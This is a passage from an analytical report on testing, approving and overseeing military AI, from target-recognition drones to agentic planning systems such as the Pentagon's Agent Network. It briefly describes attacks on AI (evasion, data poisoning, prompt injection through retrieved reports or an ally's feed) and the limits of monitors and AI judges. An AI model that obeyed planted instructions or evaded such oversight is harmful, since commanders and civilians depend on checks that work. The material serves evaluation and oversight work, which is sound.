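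Once engineers install the model in the drone, testers have to examine it again. Engineers may have compressed the model to fit a small processor, which can change its outputs. On the drone, the camera vibrates, images arrive late, and other software uses the model's labels. If the model briefly labels a lorry as a tank, a tracking program may keep following the lorry even after the model labels it correctly. The guidebook recommends adding components one at a time and testing after each addition, so that testers can locate any new fault.

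Some designers include a simpler, more dependable program as a backup, with a monitor that switches to it when the main model appears unreliable. This arrangement, called runtime assurance, can contain some of the model's worst errors. Testers must check that the monitor recognises unreliable outputs in time and that the backup performs the task adequately. They must also look for faults that arise only when control passes between the main model and the backup. If the backup is a person, testers must check whether someone who has been watching a screen for hours can take over quickly enough.

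The next tests include operators. The manual requires testers to assess whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected range of performance, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers also evaluate workload and the instructions users receive. According to the guidebook, which draws on the Pentagon's AI office for this point, trust is well calibrated when operators rely on a system as much as its performance warrants. Testers should measure this with representative soldiers, because engineers, contractors and specially chosen "golden" crews may do better than the eventual users.

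A simple test would mix correct and incorrect alerts and count how many of each the operators accept. On the road where tanks are rare, 95 of the 293 alerts are correct and 198 are false. If operators accept 90% of the correct alerts and reject 90% of the false ones, they approve about 86 real targets and 20 other vehicles. Precision rises from 32% to 81%, while recall falls from 95% to about 86%. If they approve everything because they are tired or trust the machine too much, precision stays at 32%. Testing the model alone cannot show which will happen. Operators who practised only on a balanced set, in which 98% of alerts were correct, might well learn to approve everything.

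### Realistic missions and deliberate attacks

In operational testing, soldiers use the complete system on realistic missions. Testers judge whether the system helps the soldiers accomplish the mission and whether the unit can operate and maintain it. A test of the drone might involve finding a company of tanks that moves at dusk among farm traffic while communications fail. A model can meet its recall target and still make no difference to such a mission, for example if its alerts arrive after the tanks have left.

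These missions are expensive, so testers can seldom run enough of them for the statistics above. They combine the results with those from earlier stages, as the manual directs. This requires them to argue that the earlier results still apply, and the assurance case is a natural place to record that argument.

The 299-trial calculation assumes that testers sample conditions at random, but an enemy will look for a condition that makes the system fail and create it repeatedly. The manual therefore requires live fire testing to include techniques for countering AI. One is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to deceive the system, perhaps by painting a pattern on a tank. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts misleading examples into the data. Attackers may also query a system repeatedly to learn how it responds, or to extract sensitive information about how it works.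 A newer rule, the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), covers cyber tests during development.

The results of adversarial tests are hard to express as a percentage. If a test team finds a pattern that hides a tank from the model, it has shown a weakness but not how often soldiers will encounter it. If the team finds nothing, someone with more time or a copy of the model might still succeed. A useful record includes what the team knew, which methods it tried and how long it had.

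### When performance falls under new conditions

A US Air Force experiment shows how much a change of sensor can matter. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports an account of the experiment by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The experimental model first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the model was right perhaps 25% of the time on the second sensor's data, although its confidence was about 90%.

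The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so its results don't show which change caused the failure. Simpson also summarized the test informally and did not give the number of images or a comparable accuracy figure for the first sensor. The gap between the model's performance and its confidence still matters for oversight, because a display showing 90% confidence would have encouraged operators to accept outputs that were mostly wrong.

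In a civilian study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They followed the original collection and labelling methods as closely as they could, then tested a wide range of existing models on both the old and the new images. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

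Nobody had tried to make the new photographs unusual. The researchers concluded that they were probably slightly harder than the originals, enough to lower the scores. They found little sign that developers had fitted their models to the old test sets over years of repeated use, which suggests that the leakage described above may be a smaller danger than unfamiliar images. Models that did better on the old images generally also did better on the new ones. A test score may therefore be more reliable for choosing between two suppliers than for predicting how many errors the chosen model will make in the field.

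### Simulation and its limits

Firing 2,995 missiles to test a guidance system is impractical, so programmes use simulation. Testers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times, vary one condition and search for rare failures. US forces often combine live equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces in one exercise, which they call live, virtual and constructive testing.

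But a simulated image may lack details that the model depends on and a person would never notice, such as the dust, sensor noise and compression marks in real images. A model that has learned to use these details may perform better or worse in a simulation without them, and testers may not know what is missing. The Pentagon also warns in the guidebook that small errors in the timing of sensor inputs can change the model's behaviour, and that live tests usually cover too few conditions to confirm that the simulation is accurate under others. Running more simulated trials reduces the statistical uncertainty about performance in the simulator but does not reduce any difference between the simulator and reality.

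The manual requires programmes to verify, validate and accredit their simulations, with particular attention to how faithfully they represent the system and its surroundings. The guidebook suggests running the system's actual software on its intended processors, and checking simpler simulations against more detailed ones and against live tests. CNAS (2024) recommends that test plans state when testers will use simulation, how much they will use it, and how they will validate it.

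In its 2025 study, CNAS also calls on the Pentagon to give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. This would avoid duplicated work and make results from different suppliers easier to compare. However, an error in a common tool would affect every programme that used it, so live tests would remain necessary. GAO has recommended that US test policy require iterative testing with digital twins (computer models of a particular system) and continuing input from users. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one.

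### Data that do not represent the mission

Poor data can mislead testers even in a live trial. The Pentagon notes in the guidebook that a model trained on unrepresentative data can appear effective when the test data have the same fault, for example when the training and test images come from the same test range.

A model may also learn to report tanks where there are none if nearly every training picture contains one. Engineers call this "giraffing", after models that reported nonexistent giraffes because their training pictures contained so many. A test set with the same imbalance would hide the problem because it would include few pictures without tanks, and so few chances for a false alarm.

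The guidebook recommends that testers help divide the data and find out how developers cleaned, altered and supplemented them. If the data include synthetic images, testers can check whether these vary in the same ways as real ones and look for signs that the model performs better on one kind than the other. Operators should help judge whether the images resemble the conditions of their missions, because there is no accepted measure for this. These checks depend on testers having access to the training data, and the manual tells programme managers to secure the right to it.

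### When testers lack independence

The people who know the data best are often those whose work is being tested. According to the guidebook, the data scientists who prepared the data are expected to be heavily involved in evaluating it during early development, and perhaps solely responsible for doing so. Government testers need these scientists' help to understand the data, but the test is not truly independent if the testers also accept the scientists' choice of images and measures without checking it.

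In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warns that competition with China could lead the Pentagon to field systems quickly and discover on the battlefield that they do not work as intended. A 2023 National Academies report on AI in the US Air Force described earlier testing as "notoriously under-resourced". In May 2025, the defence secretary ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office, which GAO (2026) has since reviewed.

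CNAS wants programme offices to discuss with testers and operators, from early on and continually, how to measure performance, because a technical score may not correspond to mission success and the mission may change. It also wants officials to turn principles such as "equitability" into quantities that testers can measure, and to share case studies so that testers develop the kind of experience they already have with crewed aircraft.

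These discussions could improve the tests, but they also allow a programme to change its measures after seeing bad results. The usual protection is to keep every version of the test plan, with its date and the reason for each change, and to finalise the measures before the last independent test. An auditor can then tell whether testers corrected a measure because it was irrelevant or the programme dropped it because the system had failed.

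### What a published score needs beside it

Suppose a ministry announces that its model has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. A reader would need the following facts to interpret the claim:

- the software version, and whether testers scored the model alone, the complete system or the system with its operators;
- what counted as a target, a miss and a false alarm, and the threshold for an alert;
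- the sensor, terrain, season and light, with the result for the worst condition as well as the average;
- the number of separate targets and other objects, and the number of errors on each;
- the share of targets in the test and the share that commanders expect in use;
- where the data came from, how much was synthetic, who withheld it from the developer and how often the developer had received scores on it;
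- what attacks testers tried, and with what knowledge and time.

Readers can use the counts alone to estimate how uncertain the announced rates are. If the results come from a test on 300 tanks, of which the model marked 285 as tanks, and 1,000 civilian vehicles, of which it marked 20 as tanks, a standard calculation at 95% confidence puts recall between about 92% and 97% and the false-positive rate between about 1.3% and 3.1%. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, precision could be between about 23% and 43%. Testing ten times as many vehicles would make this range much narrower.

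A ministry has good reason to keep some of these facts secret, especially the worst conditions and the attacks that succeeded, because an enemy could use them directly. Knowing how many vehicles were tested and which organisation held the data would help an enemy much less.

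## Testing generative and agentic systems

A figure such as 95% recall is meaningful for a target-recognition model because the model returns one label for each vehicle and testers know the right label. Armed forces are now buying AI whose output is harder to score. Generative AI, which includes large language models, produces new text, images or code. An agentic system, usually built around a language model, pursues a goal over many steps and chooses which tools and information to use. If a staff officer asks for a plan to move a brigade across a river, the system might look up bridges, query fuel records, calculate routes, revise its draft and return three options.

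### What the binding manual leaves out

DoD Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The Pentagon promised to update the manual when test procedures for these techniques mature. In June 2026 it launched a network of AI agents to support targeting, and by July it had not updated the manual.

Generative AI systems must still be tested despite the exclusion, because DoD Instruction 5000.98, the more general instruction that the manual supplements, still applies to them. But the manual's AI-specific duties, such as withholding an independent test dataset and setting criteria for renewed tests after fielding, do not bind a programme that buys a language model. The guidebook on developmental testing cannot impose these duties either, because it is advisory.

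The manual excludes systems that generate content, yet it requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. If a programme combines a recognition model with a language model that summarises the results, the manual seems to cover only part of the product, and an auditor should ask which part.

### Why a plan is harder to test than a label

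A planning problem has no single right answer, and two experienced officers may prefer different plans. Software testers use the term "oracle" for the standard they judge an output against. For a plan, the best available oracle is a scoring guide, and the people using it will sometimes disagree about how to apply it.

A plan can also look sound when the process that produced it was flawed. The system may have used last week's fuel report or opened a database it was not authorized to read. Testers therefore have to examine the trajectory, the whole sequence of steps that led to the answer. They cannot predict the overall result by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. For a system that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, that calculation gives about an 82% chance of completing them all correctly, but it assumes that errors are independent. Each step uses the output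 of the previous one, so an early mistake about a bridge can spoil everything after it.

Repeated trials are also less informative for these systems. The earlier figure of 299 trials for a 1% failure limit holds only if the trials are independent and the system doesn't change. Language models can give different outputs to the same input even at settings that users expect to be deterministic, and an agentic system may also remember earlier trials. If the results of any two trials had a correlation of only 0.05, 299 trials would estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 19 independent ones. Testers can wipe the memory between trials, but they would then be testing the system without the memory it would have in use.

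### Eight assumptions about the thing under test

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how far established methods depend on conditions like these. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified eight assumptions, in four groups, that the methods rely on about the system under test. Agentic systems weaken all eight, through properties such as persistent memory and delegation to other agents.

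A programme's assurance case may contain clear claims and accurate test results but lack a sound argument connecting them, because there is no good reason to infer that the fielded system will behave as the tested one did. The study proposes ten narrower claims that a programme might still be able to support.

| Group | What established tests assume | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can define in advance the range of behaviour, the inputs, and the connected tools and databases | The system has a bounded mission; reviewers can recognise a bad trajectory behind an acceptable answer; software checks high-consequence actions before they take effect |
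| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process; evidence stays valid until a declared change; the objective stays fixed | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation; they can trace its cause and judge whether it was warranted; corrections reach all the affected memory in time |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Testers have measured how the whole departs from its parts; they can observe messages between agents; they can trace failures to their origin; they can detect unplanned abilities or goals |
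| Supervisability | A human operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | None assessed |

The study uses scenarios from military headquarters to illustrate problems with testing. Its scenario for specifiability involves a system that proposes new tasks for units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers often save effort by grouping cases that should produce the same kind of behaviour and testing one from each group. Both proposals are unit reassignments, so a tester might try only the harmless one. Inputs are also hard to list in advance, because the system selects what to retrieve. A retrieved report may contain text that the model treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection, and checking the report's format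 would not reveal this.

A loss of stability is harder to notice. For example, a system might keep a picture of the sea around a group of ships, which each officer coming on watch inherits. If the picture includes the system's inferences from earlier observations without marking them as such, an evening guess that a vessel had turned north could look like a sighting by morning. No rule calls for a retest, because nobody has changed the software.

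In the composability scenario, three agents plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound, but they assume different timetables, and the conflict appears only when another agent combines them. In an ordinary headquarters, staff officers might have noticed the conflict while talking to one another. A system built from safe components may also be unsafe. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two language models, compared with less than 3% when attacking either model alone. Testing the whole system is necessary but may be inconclusive. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

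Supervisability concerns the officer who approves the system's output. When recommendations arrive at the system's pace, an approval rate of 99% may mean that the system is excellent or that the officer has stopped reading them. The study suggests recording when operators reject a recommendation, and why. It does not assess whether any method can show that supervision works, because that requires a stable baseline of system performance for judging operators' trust, as well as research on human operators that falls outside the 240 practices. This is a serious omission for readers of official statements, which usually cite a human decision-maker as reassurance.

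The study is a preprint that draws its conclusions from published methods, and the team did not run an agentic system through any of the tests. It interviewed a dozen experts found through personal contacts and shares its dataset of practices only on request. Classified programmes may have better methods. Even so, the mismatch between a one-off test and a changing system follows from how both work, so it would remain even if the team had miscounted the practices.

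### A planning assistant after three changes

A hypothetical planning assistant for a brigade headquarters uses one fixed version of a language model, reads a terrain database and unit status reports, and keeps no memory between sessions. It can draft plans but cannot send orders, because separate software blocks them. Testers give it 50 planning problems and run each one 20 times. Experienced planners judge 92% of the plans workable. In an exercise, staff officers catch most of the faulty plans.

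The assistant resembles products the Pentagon is already buying. *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts* (Jamison, 2026) describes two prototype contracts for a tool that forecasts supply needs and helps logisticians compare courses of action.

After the test, the headquarters turns on memory so that the assistant can recall earlier plans and the commander's preferences. The 92% figure now applies only to the assistant's first day, when its memory is still empty. To measure how performance changes as the memory fills, testers can save copies of it on several dates, such as day 30, and rerun the 50 problems with each copy and with a blank memory. If everything else stays the same, differences larger than the usual variation between runs come from the memory.

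Next, engineers connect an ally's intelligence feed. The earlier test results apply only when the feed is switched off, so testers need new problems in which the feed is late, contradicts the status reports or carries planted instructions. Because the assistant has memory, it may also keep using a false report after the ally has withdrawn it. For the systems it covers, Manual 5000.101 lists new data feeds among the changes that call for programmes to re-evaluate performance.

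Finally, the supplier replaces the language model, which may happen often given the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models. Like a retrained classifier, the new model may fail where the old one succeeded. It also inherits the old model's notes, so a test with a blank memory would not show how it behaves when using them.

| Evidence from the original test | After adding memory | After adding the feed | After replacing the model |
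|---|---|---|---|
| Separate software blocks orders | Holds | Holds if the feed gives the assistant no new way to act | Holds, though a short retest is sensible |
| 92% of plans are workable | Holds for a blank memory | Holds with the feed off and memory blank | Lapses, but serves as a baseline |
| Variation between runs | Measure again with saved memories | Measure again | Measure again |
| Officers catch most faulty plans | Doubtful: a wrong inference may look like a remembered fact | Doubtful: officers must also judge the feed | Doubtful: the new model may make different mistakes |
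| The problems and marking guide | Usable with saved memories | Usable with added problems | Usable if the supplier has not seen them |

The evidence about blocked orders stays valid because it concerns ordinary code outside the model. The test problems and marking guide also remain largely useful, so a programme that pays for good materials can repeat its tests cheaply. An overseer who reads only the change history would probably see the model update and the new feed but miss the changes to the memory, which occur daily without a new version number.

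One remedy the study describes is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly give it a sample of the inputs that the fielded system receives. A growing difference between their outputs would show that accumulated memory had changed the assistant's behaviour, but not which version was right.

### The evaluation system of March 2026

Suppliers often have the best tools for running these repeated tests. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov (2025), Scale AI agreed to provide both the agentic applications and its own test and evaluation capabilities for Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for AI-assisted military planning. This arrangement may be efficient, but an auditor would want to know who chose the test problems and graded the answers.

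In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a common alternative, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. The request, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, had two parts. The first was an evaluation harness, software that connects to any supplier's AI, gives it tasks, scores the results and writes a report. It had to work on classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. The second was a method for building benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with agreed scoring, for unclassified, secret and top secret work.

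Some of the requirements suit agentic systems well. ExecutiveGov reports that the harness was to evaluate agents as well as single answers, and to keep monitoring models after their first test. It was also to simulate failing networks and launch automated attacks. Officials wanted to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together to learn whether mixed teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone", as quoted by Peck, a Defense News correspondent. This comparison would provide some of the evidence on human operators that Richard and colleagues could not assess.

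Benchmarks had to stop suppliers from raising their scores by preparing for the particular tasks, and the system was not to give any company or design a built-in advantage. Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent such preparation, but it also makes the scores hard for outsiders to interpret without at least a description of the tasks and the results that trained staff achieved on them.

The request responded to a weakness that Washington analysts had also identified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended or adaptive uses. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* calls the lack of proper evaluation the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI.

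Companies had until 24 March to reply, less than two weeks after the notice appeared. It is unclear whether the request led to a contract. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Open Solicitations* page, awards often follow within 60 to 90 days, which would suggest a decision around June, but officials might not announce an award for classified work. A finished harness could rerun the planning assistant's 50 problems overnight after a model update, but it would test the assistant's accumulated memory only if someone copied that memory into the harness.

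### The promises made for Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department's AI office leads the project with three regional commands. Suppliers include Palantir, whose software underlies the Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating AI.

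The announcement commits the department to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It does not specify the tests, who will conduct them, what results would count as failure or who will receive a report. An outsider could therefore learn that testing had taken place without being able to tell whether Agent Network had done well.

The department also says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This may be accurate, but the agents still have considerable influence. If they read a thousand reports and offer three options, the commander chooses among those three. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent gains a share of decision-making when it chooses which sources to consult. A suitable test would give the same reports to an experienced staff and check whether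 the agents' options were sound and what the agents left out.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports doubts about keeping such systems under control. An unnamed defence intelligence security official said that many Pentagon offices were starting to use agents, that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge, and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. The official had no direct connection with Agent Network, so the remark is better evidence about the department as a whole than about this project. In the same article, Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues on theoretical grounds that some tasks are too complex for a language model to do reliably, because it performs a limited amount of computation for each piece of text. His argument is a reason to test each task, but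 it does not show which ones will fail, because agents can pass heavy calculations to ordinary software.

### Are narrower claims enough?

Supporters of agentic systems can reply that a force could give an agent a bounded mission, block dangerous actions as it runs and introduce it in stages, instead of having to prove that it is safe everywhere. Richard and colleagues think such narrower safety claims could still be supported if the methods mature. They leave the official who approves fielding to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

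A bounded mission has a precedent in automated driving, where developers state the roads, weather and speeds they designed a car for and then test samples from that range. A headquarters can similarly limit the planning assistant to drafting supply plans. Stating the conditions in which the assistant will work is much harder, because an enemy will try to create ones that nobody listed, so limits on the task are more dependable than limits on the conditions.

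Limits on actions provide stronger evidence. When a model tries to use a tool, software can inspect the action and block it if it breaks a written rule. In one proposed design, developers formally verify the rules before deployment, so each later check is a quick comparison. This works for a rule such as "no order leaves without an officer's approval", but not for "the plan must be sound", which nobody can state precisely enough for software to check. Most of the harm a planning assistant could do comes through its advice, and when it recommends a bad river crossing, there may be no forbidden action to block.

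Reading thousands of the recorded trajectories for faulty reasoning would take reviewers too long, so developers use another language model as a judge. In the first benchmark of agent trajectories marked by experts, no AI judge did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Such judges can help people decide which records to read first, but their approval is weak evidence for certification.

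Staged fielding can expose the assistant to real work while its mistakes still do little harm. For example, a headquarters might first run it beside the human planners without using its output, then use it for exercises, and only later for operations. Approval becomes provisional, and a named person is responsible for renewing the evidence before it expires. But this evidence accumulates slowly. Detecting a fall in the share of workable plans from 92% to 88% (at 5% significance and 80% power) requires nearly 900 independent plans before a model update and as many after it. At five plans a day, the second group would take about six months to collect, and another update would probably arrive first. Peacetime stages also provide little evidence about attacks that an enemy saves for war.

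The reply is therefore convincing for a system with a narrow task, few permissions and output that staff can check against other records, such as a draft supply table. It is much less convincing for agents that search for targets and present options within seconds, because limits on their actions do not control the quality of their advice and officers have little time to check it. In either case, someone must decide in advance how large a change in behaviour should suspend the approval. Richard and colleagues list that threshold among the main open research questions.

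## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a system

Testing always leaves some risk, and an official has to decide whether to accept it before soldiers use the system. For a weapon, lawyers also have to decide whether the armed force could lawfully use it at all. Both decisions apply only to one version of the system, used for a stated purpose in stated conditions. If engineers retrain the model or commanders use it for another purpose, the approval no longer applies and the system needs a new one.

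### What the legal review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the protocol; the United States is not, but its armed forces review new weapons under their own rules. Perry World House says the duty is arguably customary law, which would bind states that never joined the protocol.

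The law bans a few weapons outright, such as poison, but whether most military AI systems are lawful depends on the circumstances in which the force expects to use them. A munition that recognises tanks reliably in an empty desert may be unlawful to release over a town. Lawyers can therefore attach conditions to their approval, and a record that omits those conditions is misleading. The review does not authorise any particular attack, and the commander still has to judge each one.

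Lawyers can assess an artillery shell from its accuracy and blast radius, but they need results from the tests described earlier to assess a munition that uses a recognition model to choose among vehicles.

| Legal question | Test evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Can the force direct the weapon at a specific military objective? | Missed targets and false alarms on an independent test dataset, broken down by terrain, season and sensor |
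| Does it recognise what the law protects? | Results for ambulances, civilian lorries and other protected objects, counted separately |
| Can the commander limit its effects? | Trials of the limits on area and time, including trials in which communications fail |
| Can someone cancel an attack on a target that turns out to be civilian? | Trials with ordinary operators, showing how much time they had and how many wrong attacks they stopped |

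The protocol sets no maximum error rate, so the lawyer has to judge whether the measured rate is low enough and give reasons. A lawyer who reviews the weapon before testing can assess only what its designers intend. An early review can catch a design that would be unacceptable whatever the tests showed, but only a second review, after the last independent test, can take account of how the system behaves.

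### Decision aids and changes of purpose

A decision aid, such as software that ranks targets, may never undergo legal review. Because it doesn't fire anything, a ministry can classify it as an intelligence tool instead of a weapon, means or method of warfare. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would make such software subject to review.

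On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum to speed up the fielding of defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. But a sensor that classifies objects as hostile drones or birds can determine what a gunner shoots at.

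Even a full review might not catch dangers that arise only in use. Perry World House thinks that Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have satisfied the formal criteria of Article 36. The defence commentary site War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Checking each target for half an hour would take 500 hours of staff time, or about 42 people each working a twelve-hour shift. This is not an estimate of how much checking took place, but it illustrates why a legal review of a decision aid needs to cover the expected number of targets and the staff available to examine them.

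A system's purpose can also change after approval. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting. Perry World House calls this "intention creep" and argues that it should trigger a fresh review, even without a new software release. A change of doctrine can have the same effect. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. They envisage moving from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If a force made that move with software it already owned, its earlier trials of the software's operators could become irrelevant even if the code stayed the same.

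Article 36 does not require a state to publish the result of a review, the evidence behind it or even the fact that it took place. If a state publishes nothing about a system, outsiders cannot tell whether lawyers approved it, approved it with conditions or never saw it. Publishing the date of the review and the version and purpose it covered would be enough to show when a system's version or purpose was no longer the one approved. The state could still keep secret a condition such as "do not use in snow".

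### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

In the United States, some autonomous weapons need a further approval from senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three officials must approve these weapons before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering. Before fielding, the first two must approve them again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The directive that requires these approvals also created a working group whose members include the Pentagon's general counsel, its chief AI officer and the director of its operational test office.

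Many autonomous weapons are exempt from this procedure. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists several kinds, most of them defensive. They include operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on a base, weapons that defend drones in the same way, and weapons that use non-lethal force against equipment. A decision aid would ordinarily fall outside the directive, because it recommends targets for people to attack with other weapons.

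The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in a case of "urgent military need". It is unclear how often this happens. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had combined the features that trigger it, or the ones that did had received waivers.

A law summarised in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver will last. This lets the committees question a waiver while it is still in force, but it would not alert them to a programme that avoided the review by deciding that its weapon was exempt.

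The current text of DoD Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September as the deadline. There had apparently been no news of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The Department of Defense's announcement of that text, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, described a commitment to being a "transparent global leader" in such policies. The rules are public, but outsiders know far less about the decisions officials make under them.

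### Approval by level of risk in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence bases its approval process on risk instead of autonomy. Under JSP 936, each use of AI is rated for ethical risk, based on how severe and how likely the possible harm is. Projects rated minor or moderate stay with the defence organisation that runs them. Those rated major go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Those rated severe or critical go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A project can therefore go to ministers even if its budget is too small to require it.

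The rating should reflect residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. Suppose a team rates the risk of a targeting aid as severe without safeguards but moderate if an officer checks every target. The project's own organisation can then approve it, on the assumption that the officer will catch the mistakes. If the officer in fact approves nearly every target, both the rating and the level of approval were wrong. An auditor should therefore look for the operator trials behind each safeguard that lowered a rating.

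| | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| What sends a system to senior officials | Autonomy in a weapon, unless an exemption applies | A high rating for residual risk |
| When they decide | Before formal development and before fielding | After an assessment at the outset, repeated after material changes that affect the risk |
| How a project can avoid them | An exemption, or a waiver for urgent military need | A low rating, which may rest on untested safeguards |
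| Who hears about it | Congressional committees, if there is a waiver | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, through annual statements from each major defence organisation |

The British route is better suited to decision aids, because it covers them from the start and reopens the decision when their purpose changes. The American trigger is harder to avoid, because whether a weapon can select and engage a target without an operator is largely a matter of fact. Under the British route, a team that wants a quick approval can usually find a reason to call a risk moderate.

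The annual British statements must rest on auditable evidence. The ministry says that senior leaders' records of risk decisions will give assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". Parliament therefore receives the ministers' assurance about the system rather than the evidence itself.

### The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

Both routes depend on officials having time to study the evidence. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The AI Acceleration Strategy it released that month set a far shorter timetable. According to War on the Rocks, it requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable on the market, within 30 days of their release, and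 leaves the method to later guidance. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring.

Non-statutory requirements are those the department imposed on itself. The manual on operational testing is departmental policy, so at least some of its rules, perhaps including the one on withheld test data, seem to fall within the board's authority. The duty to notify Congress about waivers of Directive 3000.09 falls outside that authority because it is set by law.

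The case for approving systems quickly is sometimes strong. Certifying that software is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while suppliers update their models every few months, so the approved version may be several generations old by the time approval arrives. Delay can also contribute to deaths, for example if drones attack a base while it waits six months for a device that would have stopped them. Under Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. When tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, approvers are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while others complete the paperwork.

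Parts of the memorandum would suit a careful programme. An interim approval with an expiry date forces officials to review the system again. The memorandum also tells approvers to reuse another service's test results for the same configuration and use, and repeating those tests would add little. But an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and the principles that ExecutiveGov lists include no matching duty for one who approves. Over time, that difference is likely to make approval the easier choice. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon had issued a corrected copy of the memorandum.

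War on the Rocks considers the removal of barriers long overdue, but objects that the Pentagon sped up adoption without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. The unit responsible for AI assurance lost staff just as it began work on clearer test procedures. The operational test office, which lost about half its staff in 2025, has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In May 2026 the department raised the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most classified networks from one to eight, with no comparable increase in evaluators. If nobody has identified how a model fails, it may also take longer to prove useful, because operators who do not trust it will work around it.

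Whether 30 days is enough depends on the test. A computer can rerun thousands of labelled images overnight, but expert judgement takes longer. At five plans a day, testers of the planning assistant in the last section would collect 150 plans from the updated model in 30 days. By comparing these with 150 from the old model, at the same significance and power as before, they could detect a large fall in the share of workable plans, from 92% to about 81%, but not a smaller fall to 88%.

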